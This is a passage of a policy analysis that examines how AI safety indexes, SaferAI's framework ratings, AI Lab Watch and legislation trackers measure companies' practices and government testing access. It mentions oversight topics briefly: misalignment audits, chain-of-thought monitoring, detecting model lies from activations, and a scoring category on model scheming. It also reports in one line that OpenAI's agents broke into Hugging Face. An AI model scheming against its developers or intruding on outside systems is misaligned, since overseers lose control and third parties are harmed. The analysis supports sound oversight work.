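OpenAI's entry is the fullest. CAISI tested GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and UK AISI tested it on cybersecurity. The deepest access OpenAI gave any outside tester was to a version of the model without its trained refusals or filters. Testers who needed it could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. UK AISI received prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and its policy on biological content, none of which was public.

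Anthropic gave UK AISI unreleased versions of Opus 4.7. The institute tested the model's cyber abilities and audited it for behaviour relevant to misalignment, with full access to its chain of thought.

No company reports giving testers access to a model's activations or gradients, the internal signals that the EU code lists as examples of adequate access. State testers may therefore have had good access by current standards without being able to examine a model's hidden layers, which Goyal and colleagues found crucial for detecting its lies.

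OpenAI also reported in the survey that outsiders finished testing the model only after a period of broad use inside the company. CAISI and UK AISI could still inform a decision about public release. In its summary, the institute calls OpenAI the only company to disclose how external testing related to internal use, but its grading sheet records that outsiders finished testing Meta's model before broad internal use.

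Despite this detail, the indicator doesn't distinguish a government laboratory from a contractor. Meta's entry lists eight outside organisations and no government, while Anthropic's lists only one government laboratory. One reviewer complained of Anthropic's "minimal external footprint", and the institute praised OpenAI's "diverse engagement with external testing". The range of testers doesn't measure government access, though a wide range is reasonable to want from a company.

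The emphasis on publication can even count against state testing. OpenAI explained that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, citing some government testing by CAISI and UK AISI. A classified test might give officials the best available view of a model but earn the company little credit for letting its testers publish. The state laboratories do better on financial independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, but lists CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it.

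Several facts that a government would need are missing:

- OpenAI and Google DeepMind both put their longest continuous period of outside access at more than two weeks and no more than three. Neither entry shows how long a particular state laboratory had, and Anthropic's gives no length at all.
- The sheets don't record requests for access that a company refused, or whether a government could have insisted.
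- They don't show whether a state laboratory's findings changed a release.
- They don't show whether officials received the private testers' reports.

An empty cell is also weak evidence that no government testing took place, because NIST did not name the models that CAISI had evaluated. The grading sheets cover one main model per company and mention CAISI's pre-release work only for GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind may have worked with a government laboratory on another model, or confidentially on the one covered.

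If a company stopped working with a state laboratory, the index's next edition might show it. The company could disclose the change in the survey, or its next model card could leave out the laboratory's name. If the company ignored the survey, the institute could rely only on the model card and press coverage.

### Lobbying, military sales and government orders

Another indicator in the Information Sharing domain tracks how companies respond to proposed safety laws. It is the closest the index comes to measuring lawful erosion, because it can detect a company's pressure to weaken a law before a legislature acts. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, for backtracking on legislation in Illinois within a month and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. They found Google DeepMind "largely uncooperative on policy" and Anthropic generally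 positive. If the lobbying succeeded, the index would score the companies' part in it but not the weakened law. The grading sheets quote relevant laws only as background for the reviewers, so a repealed provision might drop out of the next edition.

The new indicator on military use, like Stanford's on government contracts, concerns the government as a customer and not as a tester.

The index does not score what governments do with their powers. The institute recounts in its introduction that in June the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. This was about as forceful as any government action on a frontier model has been, but none of the 37 indicators covers it.

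### How much a change would move the score

If every reviewer weighted the indicators within a domain equally, the notification indicator would make up 1/60 of the overall score, because it is one of ten indicators in one of six domains. A company that moved from F to A+ on notifications would gain 4.3/60, or about 0.07 points. Google DeepMind's overall score fell by that much between the last two editions, and its grade remained a C.

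External testing is one of six indicators in its domain, so it would count for 1/36 of the total score. Dropping from A+ to F on it would lower a company's score by about 0.12 points, and losing government testers while keeping private ones would lower it by less. Anthropic is 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI, so neither change could reverse their order.

The reviewers were free to use other weights, and nobody outside the panel knows which they used. Moving from F to A+ on notifications would not change the overall score if all the reviewers ignored notifications, and would raise it by 4.3/6, or about 0.72, if they all let notifications decide the entire domain grade. The published averages can't narrow that range.

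Letter grades make small changes even harder to see, because most of them are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart. With equal weights, even going from F to A+ on notifications would change the domain grade by only 0.43. If a company merely withdrew a vague promise to inform governments, a reviewer might well give it the same letter.

### Whether to trust the institute

The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that describes good practices poorly, because it relies mainly on public information and companies control most of what they disclose. It also can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. For instance, it has to take OpenAI's description of CAISI's access on trust. CAISI and UK AISI could confirm or correct such accounts, but the institute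 sends its survey only to companies.

Another objection concerns the institute itself. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said in a statement accompanying the summer edition that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so its customers can build in the safety controls they need.

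In the institute's defence, reviewers award the grades, not the institute itself. It chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it published the evidence they read, so a sceptic can check it and reach a different grade.

This defence is stronger for the evidence than for the grades. The institute chooses the panel, the indicators and the material in the files, and it doesn't publish individual reviewers' grades, so readers can't tell whether one or two severe reviewers lowered a company's grade. Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators also concern the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute describes this statement elsewhere in the sheets as its own. A company can have sound reasons to refuse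 both requests, but it may lose marks for information sharing if it does.

The institute's position is less of a problem for the narrower question of government access. It wants companies to notify authorities and let outsiders test their models, so it has good reason to publicise any loss of access it learns about. The more likely problem is that it won't learn about one. Participation in its survey did not grow between the last two editions, though Tegmark told Axios that participation shows companies care and contrasted it with the initial lack of interest. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five of eight companies had taken part in the winter survey. Five of nine took part in the summer. Meta answered the summer survey, and xAI stayed out for the first time since the first edition.

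## SaferAI's ratings of company safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks from their models. Companies give these safety frameworks different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. SaferAI rates only these frameworks, which are one of six domains in the AI Safety Index. A framework is the obvious place for a company to promise that it will warn a government about a dangerous model. California and the EU also refer to frameworks in their AI rules, so even a rating of the text alone could provide some information about government oversight.

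The idea of company safety frameworks dates from 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies that have published one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Six more companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had promised a framework at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 but hadn't published one. They have no score, so the ratings don't rank them below companies that published weak frameworks.

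SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, considered everything a company had published, including model cards and research papers, and gave a mark out of five. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* put every company far below the "strong" grade, which required a score above four. Chow, in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, named xAI as the worst offender. By July 2025, SaferAI was scoring only safety frameworks. It had moved to 65 criteria and a scale from 0% to 100%, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

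Stelling and colleagues give several reasons for dropping the other documents. A framework is a standing commitment, whereas a model card may describe something a company did once. Big companies also publish more, which could favour them, and model cards vary in detail even within one company. These are good reasons if the aim is to compare commitments fairly. But companies that credit a state laboratory with testing a model tend to do so in the model card, so the change removed the best public evidence of government access.

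### From a sentence in a policy to a percentage

The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification (9 criteria) covers how a company lists known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation (15) covers how much risk the company will accept, and which warning signs and safeguards it ties to that limit.
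- Risk treatment (21) covers the safeguards themselves and the monitoring of whether they still work.
- Risk governance (20) covers who decides, who can object, who audits, and what the company tells outsiders.

Scorers choose from seven marks. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the topic, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a decent one with important gaps. The top marks are 75%, 90% and 100%. A company earns less for writing "we may consider" than "we will", because outsiders can't hold it to something it only said it might do.

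One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked the marks for consistency across companies. Stanford's index had two people score every item independently and reported how often they agreed. Stelling and colleagues don't report an agreement rate, but they publish their reasoning for all 780 marks, with quotations, in over 100,000 words.

SaferAI's total for each company includes a mark for sharing information with other companies and government bodies. In the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than the second of its AI Safety Levels. It also promised to share worrying findings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with organisations such as AI safety institutes. Anthropic got 90% because these are firm promises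 that say what it will share and with whom. Google DeepMind listed the kinds of information it would share but referred only to "appropriate government authorities", and got 50%. OpenAI mentioned working with governments without saying what it would tell them, and got 10%.

The criterion counts for a third of the section on transparency, which counts for 5% of governance, which counts for 25% of the total:

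90 × 1/3 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.375

Anthropic's promise therefore supplies less than 0.4 of its 34 points.

### The scores

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
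| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all companies | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows the score a company would get if it copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues call this score the peer ceiling, and it is three times the median.

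SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and G42's result may be fair, since a company advised by the people who set the criteria should do well on them.

In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Only xAI's score has since changed by more than a point. The newer scores are already partly out of date, because Anthropic's is based on version 2.2 of its policy, which version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced on 24 February 2026.

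### Standards borrowed from aviation and nuclear power

The criteria come from a risk management framework that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, wrote with colleagues. It adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Campos also co-wrote the ratings paper, so the same small group chose the standard and rated companies against it.

The standard may not suit AI. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades of accidents and near misses, but nobody has comparable data on how often a frontier model would help someone build a weapon. One criterion requires companies to state their acceptable risk as a severity multiplied by a probability, both in numbers. It makes up 2.3% of the total score, and all twelve companies score zero on it.

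Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for a young field, and describe their benchmark as aspirational. They defend it by arguing that regulators, investors and the public may expect as much assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also argue that planning ahead matters more for AI than for aircraft, because a single AI accident could be irreversible, leaving little room to learn from accidents. Companies could do much better without waiting for new science, since each provision behind the peer ceiling is already in some company's framework.

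This last argument works well for governance, where the best provisions together reach 75% and the missing pieces are familiar, such as risk officers and internal auditors. It is weaker for risk analysis, where the best provisions together reach only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed there may not exist yet, and they don't know whether a practice that works in one company would work in another. So a low total is only partly the result of companies choosing not to adopt known practices.

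The objection hardly applies to the criteria on governments, because a company can promise to contact a regulator without having decades of accident data.

### The criteria that concern authorities

Five criteria deal with regulators, incidents or external audit. The table shows each criterion's share of the total score, calculated from the published weights, and each company's mark on it.

| | Sharing test results, including with authorities | Sharing information with peers and governments | Consulting regulators or the public on acceptable risk | Escalation procedures for incidents | External auditors |
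|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total | 1.06% | 0.42% | 0.88% | 1.56% | 2.50% |
| Anthropic | 90% | 90% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Meta | 25% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| xAI | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
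| Nvidia | 50% | 50% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Together they account for 6.4% of the total, and most of that has little to do with governments. The auditors are private firms, and a company can satisfy the audit criterion without sending a report to any official. The criterion on incidents mainly covers what happens inside the company. Nvidia scores highest on it because it promises regular safety drills, and Anthropic gets credit for planning how to pause training and restrict access. There is no separate criterion for a duty to report incidents to an authority.

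This leaves about 1.5% for the two criteria on sharing test results and other information, and companies can earn much of that without telling a government anything. To get full marks for sharing test results, a company must notify the authorities promptly when a model crosses a risk threshold and also publish its assessments. Because a single mark covers both, a company can make up for not notifying officials by publishing. OpenAI gets 75% although it doesn't commit to alert anyone when a model reaches its most dangerous level, "Critical". Google DeepMind gets 50% because it aims to inform the authorities in some such cases but doesn't commit to publishing its results. The higher score therefore probably goes to the company less likely to warn officials.

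Another six criteria, worth 8% together, give companies credit for letting outsiders look for unknown risks, check their risk models, or vet and repeat their tests. A company gets the same credit whether a state laboratory or a contractor does this work. A further criterion is for promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings, and all twelve companies score zero on it. Evaluators are still negotiating this point with Anthropic and OpenAI, yet it counts for less than 0.2% of the total.

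Anthropic's total score would fall by 1.3 points if it deleted every promise to share test results or other information with anyone outside the company, and by less if it deleted only its promises to governments. OpenAI, which scores zero for how often it repeats its tests, could gain almost as much (1.25 points) by committing to an exemplary schedule for repeating them.

### When a company rewrites its policy

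SaferAI's method works best when a company weakens a commitment. In a draft framework published in February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. In the final version, published in August, it dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's marks for outside verification, external auditors, escalation and information sharing.

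Changes of this kind now have legal weight. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. It remains unclear what would count as a violation, but if a company changes "will notify" to "may notify", the state presumably has less to enforce, even though the law hasn't changed. On this point, SaferAI's marks come close to measuring a government's power to demand information.

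Frameworks are public and a typical edit affects only a few criteria, so a scorer could record the change within days. The published scores have taken longer. Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, and the paper came out in December. The paper's current text cites web pages accessed in mid-March 2026, nearly three weeks after Anthropic's version 3.0 took effect. It mentions the new Anthropic version but scores the old one.

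A company can also weaken a commitment without lowering its total score. Stelling and colleagues list five ways in which Google DeepMind weakened its framework between versions 2.0 and 3.0. For example, it replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function", and it can now justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors' models already pose. Yet its total was 20% both in July 2025 and in the paper, so higher marks elsewhere must have offset any marks it lost.

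Scores can also change because scorers change their minds. In a table of the same criteria that the Future of Life Institute (2025) used for its July index, OpenAI has 10% for justifying the risks it leaves out. Stelling and colleagues give it 50%, and they don't list OpenAI among the companies that updated their frameworks during the analysis. If the table reproduces SaferAI's earlier marks, this reassessment alone raised OpenAI's total by two points, more than Anthropic would lose by deleting all its promises to share information.

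Anthropic's new version drops the pledge to pause unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces that pledge to the first version of the policy, and the panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised the change. SaferAI's criterion on halting development carries 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic had scored 50% on it, so dropping the pledge can lower its score on that criterion by at most 1.6 points of the total. The new version also has a section on how Anthropic selects external reviewers and what access they get, which could win some points back. Readers would therefore have to look at the individual marks to see that the pledge had gone.

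Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic published its reasons for the change, but they found no clear justification for the xAI and Google DeepMind edits. They also cite the argument that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. A company that drops an unworkable rule may manage risk better afterwards, even though its score falls.

### Promises and conduct

SaferAI's website, as quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, describes the ratings as covering companies' "risk management practices". Stelling and colleagues are more careful in their paper, where they take frameworks at face value and warn that they may underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that doesn't keep its commitments. They can't tell these cases apart without independent audits.

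xAI is their example of a broken promise. It committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described a persistent gap between frameworks and actual practice across the industry in December 2025.

OpenAI is the opposite case. Its framework scores 10% for sharing information with peers and governments, which makes it one of the companies least committed on paper to informing governments. Yet its record of state testing is among the most open, since it let both CAISI and UK AISI test GPT-5.5 before release.

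The marks also show whether a framework describes a process, but give little evidence of whether the process works. A company can set a danger threshold so high that no model reaches it, or hire an auditor who lacks the skill to find anything. Checking whether a process works requires access to material that companies don't publish. METR had some of this material when it examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. Marking Anthropic's policy would not have revealed this weakness in the argument, though the criticism doesn't mean that METR found the risk to be high.

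The rating excludes even some written commitments to governments. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy rather than its separate compliance framework of December 2025, which covers reporting to the authorities, because the policy was more comprehensive. That choice is sensible for a rating of risk management, but it leaves out the document most relevant to an official waiting for an incident report.

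Access that depends on a contract or a statute can end without changing any score. If Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI ended, the company could leave its promise to inform "a relevant U.S. Government entity" in its policy and keep its 90% score. If California repealed SB 53, companies could leave their frameworks unchanged and keep their scores, but the state would lose its power to fine them for breaking their promises.

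## AI Lab Watch and the problem of upkeep

AI Lab Watch was a website where one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, scored AI companies on what they were doing to prevent catastrophes. He considered companies' research, tests and security as well as their written policies, which are all that SaferAI rates. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores are now a historical record. For anyone monitoring oversight, they are mainly useful as an example of what happens to a tracker when nobody updates it.

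Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He was looking for an institutional home, and expected the response to determine whether he kept spending most of his time on it. He posted nothing on the site's blog between 4 November 2024 and 18 April 2025. In May 2025 he announced in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that he had replaced the scorecard and redone its content from scratch.

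Stein-Perlman maintained the new version for about four months. He then wrote in a notice on the site, without giving a reason, that he was no longer maintaining it as of September 2025 and might return or hand it to someone else.

### Actions, weights and judgement

For the scorecard, Stein-Perlman listed actions that a company could take to make AI safer, grouped them into seven categories and gave each company a percentage score in every category. The table shows the scores that AI Lab Watch (2025) listed on 13 July 2025. He made small changes to them before he stopped.

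| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
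| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Weighted score | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

"Scheming" here means a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working around their safety measures to gain power. The category was worth a fifth of the total, and no company scored above 8% on it. Security scores were even lower, because the standard was that by the time AI greatly speeds up research, a company must be protected against top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. Much of the scorecard therefore measured preparation for future models, and a low total did not mean a company's current products were dangerous.

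Stein-Perlman weighted each topic by how important it was for safety and by how much his criteria could reveal about it. Outsiders can see little of a confidential testing agreement, so a careful scorer might give government access a low weight even if he thought it very important.

### Sharing information, and with whom

Companies earned credit in the information-sharing category for sharing information on incidents, risks and capabilities, though Stein-Perlman did not want them to share all their research on making models more capable. In describing the category, he didn't specify whether companies should share this information with the public, other companies or a government, but he worked from public information.

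The category also had little effect on the total. If Anthropic had stopped sharing everything the category covers, its overall score would have dropped by 2.8 points, to about 25%, but it would still have ranked first. For xAI, by contrast, this category supplied more than two of its three points.

None of the seven category descriptions mentions testing by a government, which Stein-Perlman covered in his blog posts instead. For his May 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, he looked for companies that had recently given an outside evaluator access to a model before release. He found one case, Google DeepMind sharing a model with UK AISI, and called that access minimal. He corrected the post after a reader, Mary Phuong, pointed out that he had left out the outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

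Stein-Perlman also doubted reports by Politico and the British government that AI companies had committed to give UK AISI access to their models before release. He suspected that both accounts stemmed from a session at Britain's AI safety summit that had produced no specific commitments, and he was puzzled that the companies hadn't clarified the matter. Anyone scoring an indicator from those reports might have credited the companies with a promise they had never made.

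His September 2024 checklist, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommends that companies offer their models before release to UK AISI, its American counterpart and two private evaluators, METR and Apollo. The evaluators should at least get a version without trained refusals or filters, and ideally be able to train the model further. They should also be free to publish their results. A scorer using this checklist could record that a government institute still had access, but now only to the filtered model.

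The site had other pages relevant to lawful erosion. One listed companies' commitments, and Stein-Perlman intended to keep it up to date. AI Lab Watch's *New page* announced a collection of "integrity incidents" and mentioned another page on companies' policy advocacy. All three pages were in an unscored section, so evidence there that a company had broken a commitment or lobbied against a safety law did not by itself change its score.

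### What does 37% mean?

Stein-Perlman told readers of AI Lab Watch that he endorsed the words more than the numbers, and that the weights and scores were "largely judgment calls". When he announced the new version, he said he saw it mostly as a collection of information.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, asked Stein-Perlman why the site had so many numbers if he didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He said they contained a lot of real information, and he didn't know how to make them less prominent without losing their value. Oliver Habryka, who helped design the site, defended the numbers as a way to navigate it. Without them, he argued, readers would face a mass of prose, whereas a very high or low score shows them where to look.

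Another commenter, Anders Lindström, called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Many readers disagreed with him, but nobody in the thread answered his question.

The percentage is one person's estimate of how much of his own list a company has done. A company with 50% hasn't removed half the risk, and may not even have taken half the listed actions, because the actions carry different weights. The estimate is good enough to separate Anthropic at 27% from Microsoft at 3%, and Habryka's defence works for readers who click through to the details. It works much less well for readers following one company over time, since a rise of three points could mean that the company's conduct improved or that the scorer changed his mind. SaferAI's marks have the same weakness, but its scorers at least defined what 25% and 50% stand for.

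### Checking the companies' evidence

In May 2025 Stein-Perlman launched a second, narrower site, AISafetyClaims.org. AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish the results as evidence that the models are safe to release. He read these reports to see whether the results supported that conclusion, and wrote in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that they mostly did not.

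One problem was that companies rarely explained what result would have worried them. Another was poor elicitation, meaning that the testers did not get the best performance the model was capable of. They might withhold tools, for example, or allow only one attempt at a task that a real user could try ten times. His examples, from that post and from *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, include the following:

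- OpenAI concluded that o3 could not yet meaningfully help novices create biological threats. The model had done well on one of four biology tests and had matched or beaten human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain how it reached its conclusion.
- Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of chemical and biological threats, without comparing the scores with human performance. On its only test of AI research ability, it first reported a score of about 0.15. When it later allowed the model several attempts, the figure rose to about 0.72.
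- Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 21% on a set of AI research tasks on which METR had got 51% from the same model. Anthropic said that the two results were not directly comparable.
- Meta concluded from low scores on a cybersecurity test that language models were unlikely to disrupt the field. Other researchers let models use tools and reason step by step, and the score on one part rose from 5% to 100%.
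- xAI had not yet tested its models for dangerous capabilities at all.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked and accepts that some of the companies' choices may be better justified than their summaries suggest. A commenter on the *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* post defended Anthropic's high thresholds because existing tests rarely require a model to remember much over a long task, so a model could do well on them and still be of limited use. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring danger from a high score, but a company should still explain its threshold.

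The findings are relevant to a government's ability to analyse what it receives. An official who has only the published report can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. A state laboratory with its own access to the model can rerun the test with better tools. Stein-Perlman was sceptical that company evaluations do much to inform governments, and wrote that he didn't "really see it".

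Within about three months, the companies had changed their argument. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, but said that safeguards made the models safe enough to release. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman found decent evidence for Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters against misuse, almost no information about Google DeepMind's, and dubious claims from xAI. Even as he added a small scorecard on the subject to AISafetyClaims.org, he warned that parts of the site were out of date and did not yet cover GPT-5 or recent news about xAI.

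### When the updates stop

An abandoned scorecard looks much like a maintained one whose subjects haven't changed. A reader who finds the July 2025 scores today will see Anthropic in the lead and Google DeepMind and OpenAI some way behind. They won't see that Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, or that Britain has reportedly lost early access to new models. The detection delay for an annual index is long but limited, because the next edition will cover the year's events, whereas the delay for an abandoned tracker has no limit.

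Stein-Perlman did better than many maintainers by announcing that he had stopped. Yet the introduction directly below the notice still described him, in the present tense, as tracking what AI companies were doing. Copies made before September don't have the notice. The July scorecard is stamped "Up to date as of July 13", without a year, so a reader who found a copy in July 2026 could easily have thought it was current. People were still using the site's research list in 2026.

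An outdated record can understate or overstate government oversight. His May 2024 finding that evaluators had little access before release was out of date by August, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Anyone who relied on it after that would have underestimated what the US government could see. If a government loses access, an old record overstates its oversight, and officials have less reason to check a reassuring entry than a worrying one.

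A dependable tracker therefore needs to record when each entry last changed and when somebody last checked it. An entry that last changed in 2024 is evidence of stability if a researcher checked it last week, but it is only evidence about 2024 if nobody has checked it since. After a set period without a check, the site could automatically mark the entry as "unknown", so that the warning wouldn't depend on a maintainer who may have left.

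A tracker also needs money for routine checking, which is dull and hard for volunteers to keep up. The money should not come from the companies it scores. Having an organisation behind the tracker also helps, because the work can continue when one person leaves. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, is in its eighth year under the Responsible AI Collaborative, a name meant to signal that it was never a one-person project. The organisation has kept the database running, but companies and governments have not shared the incident data it most needs in the way its founders hoped.

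Finding a successor is harder for a scorecard that depends on personal judgement. A new maintainer of AI Lab Watch could update the facts but might disagree with Stein-Perlman about what deserves 35%. The first scores after the handover would then reflect both changes in the companies and the change of scorer. To separate the two, the old and new maintainers would need to score the same evidence independently before the handover, as Stanford's pairs of researchers do for each edition.

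Some of the checking could be automatic. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, who seems to have worked on METR's side of its collaboration with Anthropic, proposed that if at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too. Companies would run a small login tool that showed METR any change in permissions. If the rule became law, a government-approved auditor would take METR's place. The evaluator would then learn of lost access without waiting for a survey or the next model card, but the public would learn of it only if the evaluator were free to tell them.

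Trackers also need to keep old versions available. Stein-Perlman's 2025 scorecard replaced the 2024 one on the site, whereas Stanford and the Future of Life Institute publish each edition separately. To show that a company has withdrawn a state laboratory's access, a researcher has to show that the laboratory once had it. The company may have edited its own page since then, so a dated copy of the tracker's old entry, with its evidence, may be the only public proof.

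## Trackers of AI legislation

A reader who wants to know whether a government has the legal right to demand information from companies would naturally turn to a tracker of AI legislation, since ratings of the companies can't show this.

Four trackers of AI legislation together cover the US states, the US federal government and most large economies. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves lawmakers in all 50 states, lists state AI bills. The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, publishes the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), a narrower list of state bills that would bind private companies across industries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, collects government AI policies in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025). The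 policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) counts enacted AI laws and US federal AI regulations.

| Tracker | Unit | Details | Coverage | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL | State bill | Subject category | US states and territories; 1,033 AI bills in 2025 | One list per legislative year |
| IAPP | State bill or law | Stage reached, type of AI, 12 kinds of duty and who bears them | Eight signed laws and 55 active entries in March 2026 | Dated editions at no set interval |
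| OECD | Government policy or initiative | Includes who last updated the entry, and when | Over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations | When an official contact or OECD.AI expert makes a change |
| AI Index | Enacted law or federal regulation | Mostly yearly totals, with descriptions of a few examples | G20 countries, the 50 US states and US federal agencies | Once a year |

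### What each tracker leaves out

NCSL's figure comes from Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), which breaks the 1,033 bills down by subject. Only 0.8% of them, or about eight bills, come under "Oversight/Governance", compared with 13.3% for health. The number of bills that concerned oversight could be higher. In the same breakdown, private-sector use accounts for 10.5%, or about 108 bills, yet IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that NCSL tracked 589 private-sector AI bills that year. The larger number presumably includes bills on health, housing and other subjects that also bind companies. Bills that give a government access to information could be spread across the categories in the same way.

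The IAPP's most useful field for this purpose is its code for the type of AI, which marks provisions that apply only to foundation models, frontier models or similar general-purpose systems. Two of the eight signed laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, have this code, as do 13 of the 55 active entries. Four of those 13 are from Illinois. SB 315, another Illinois measure on frontier developers, isn't on the March list.

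The fields for duties are less helpful because one column covers both explaining an automated decision to a consumer and reporting an AI incident to a government. IAPP acknowledges that these duties differ, but groups them because both come after the event. A law requiring a bank to explain why its software rejected a loan would therefore get a mark in the same column as a law requiring a developer to tell a state it has lost control of a model.

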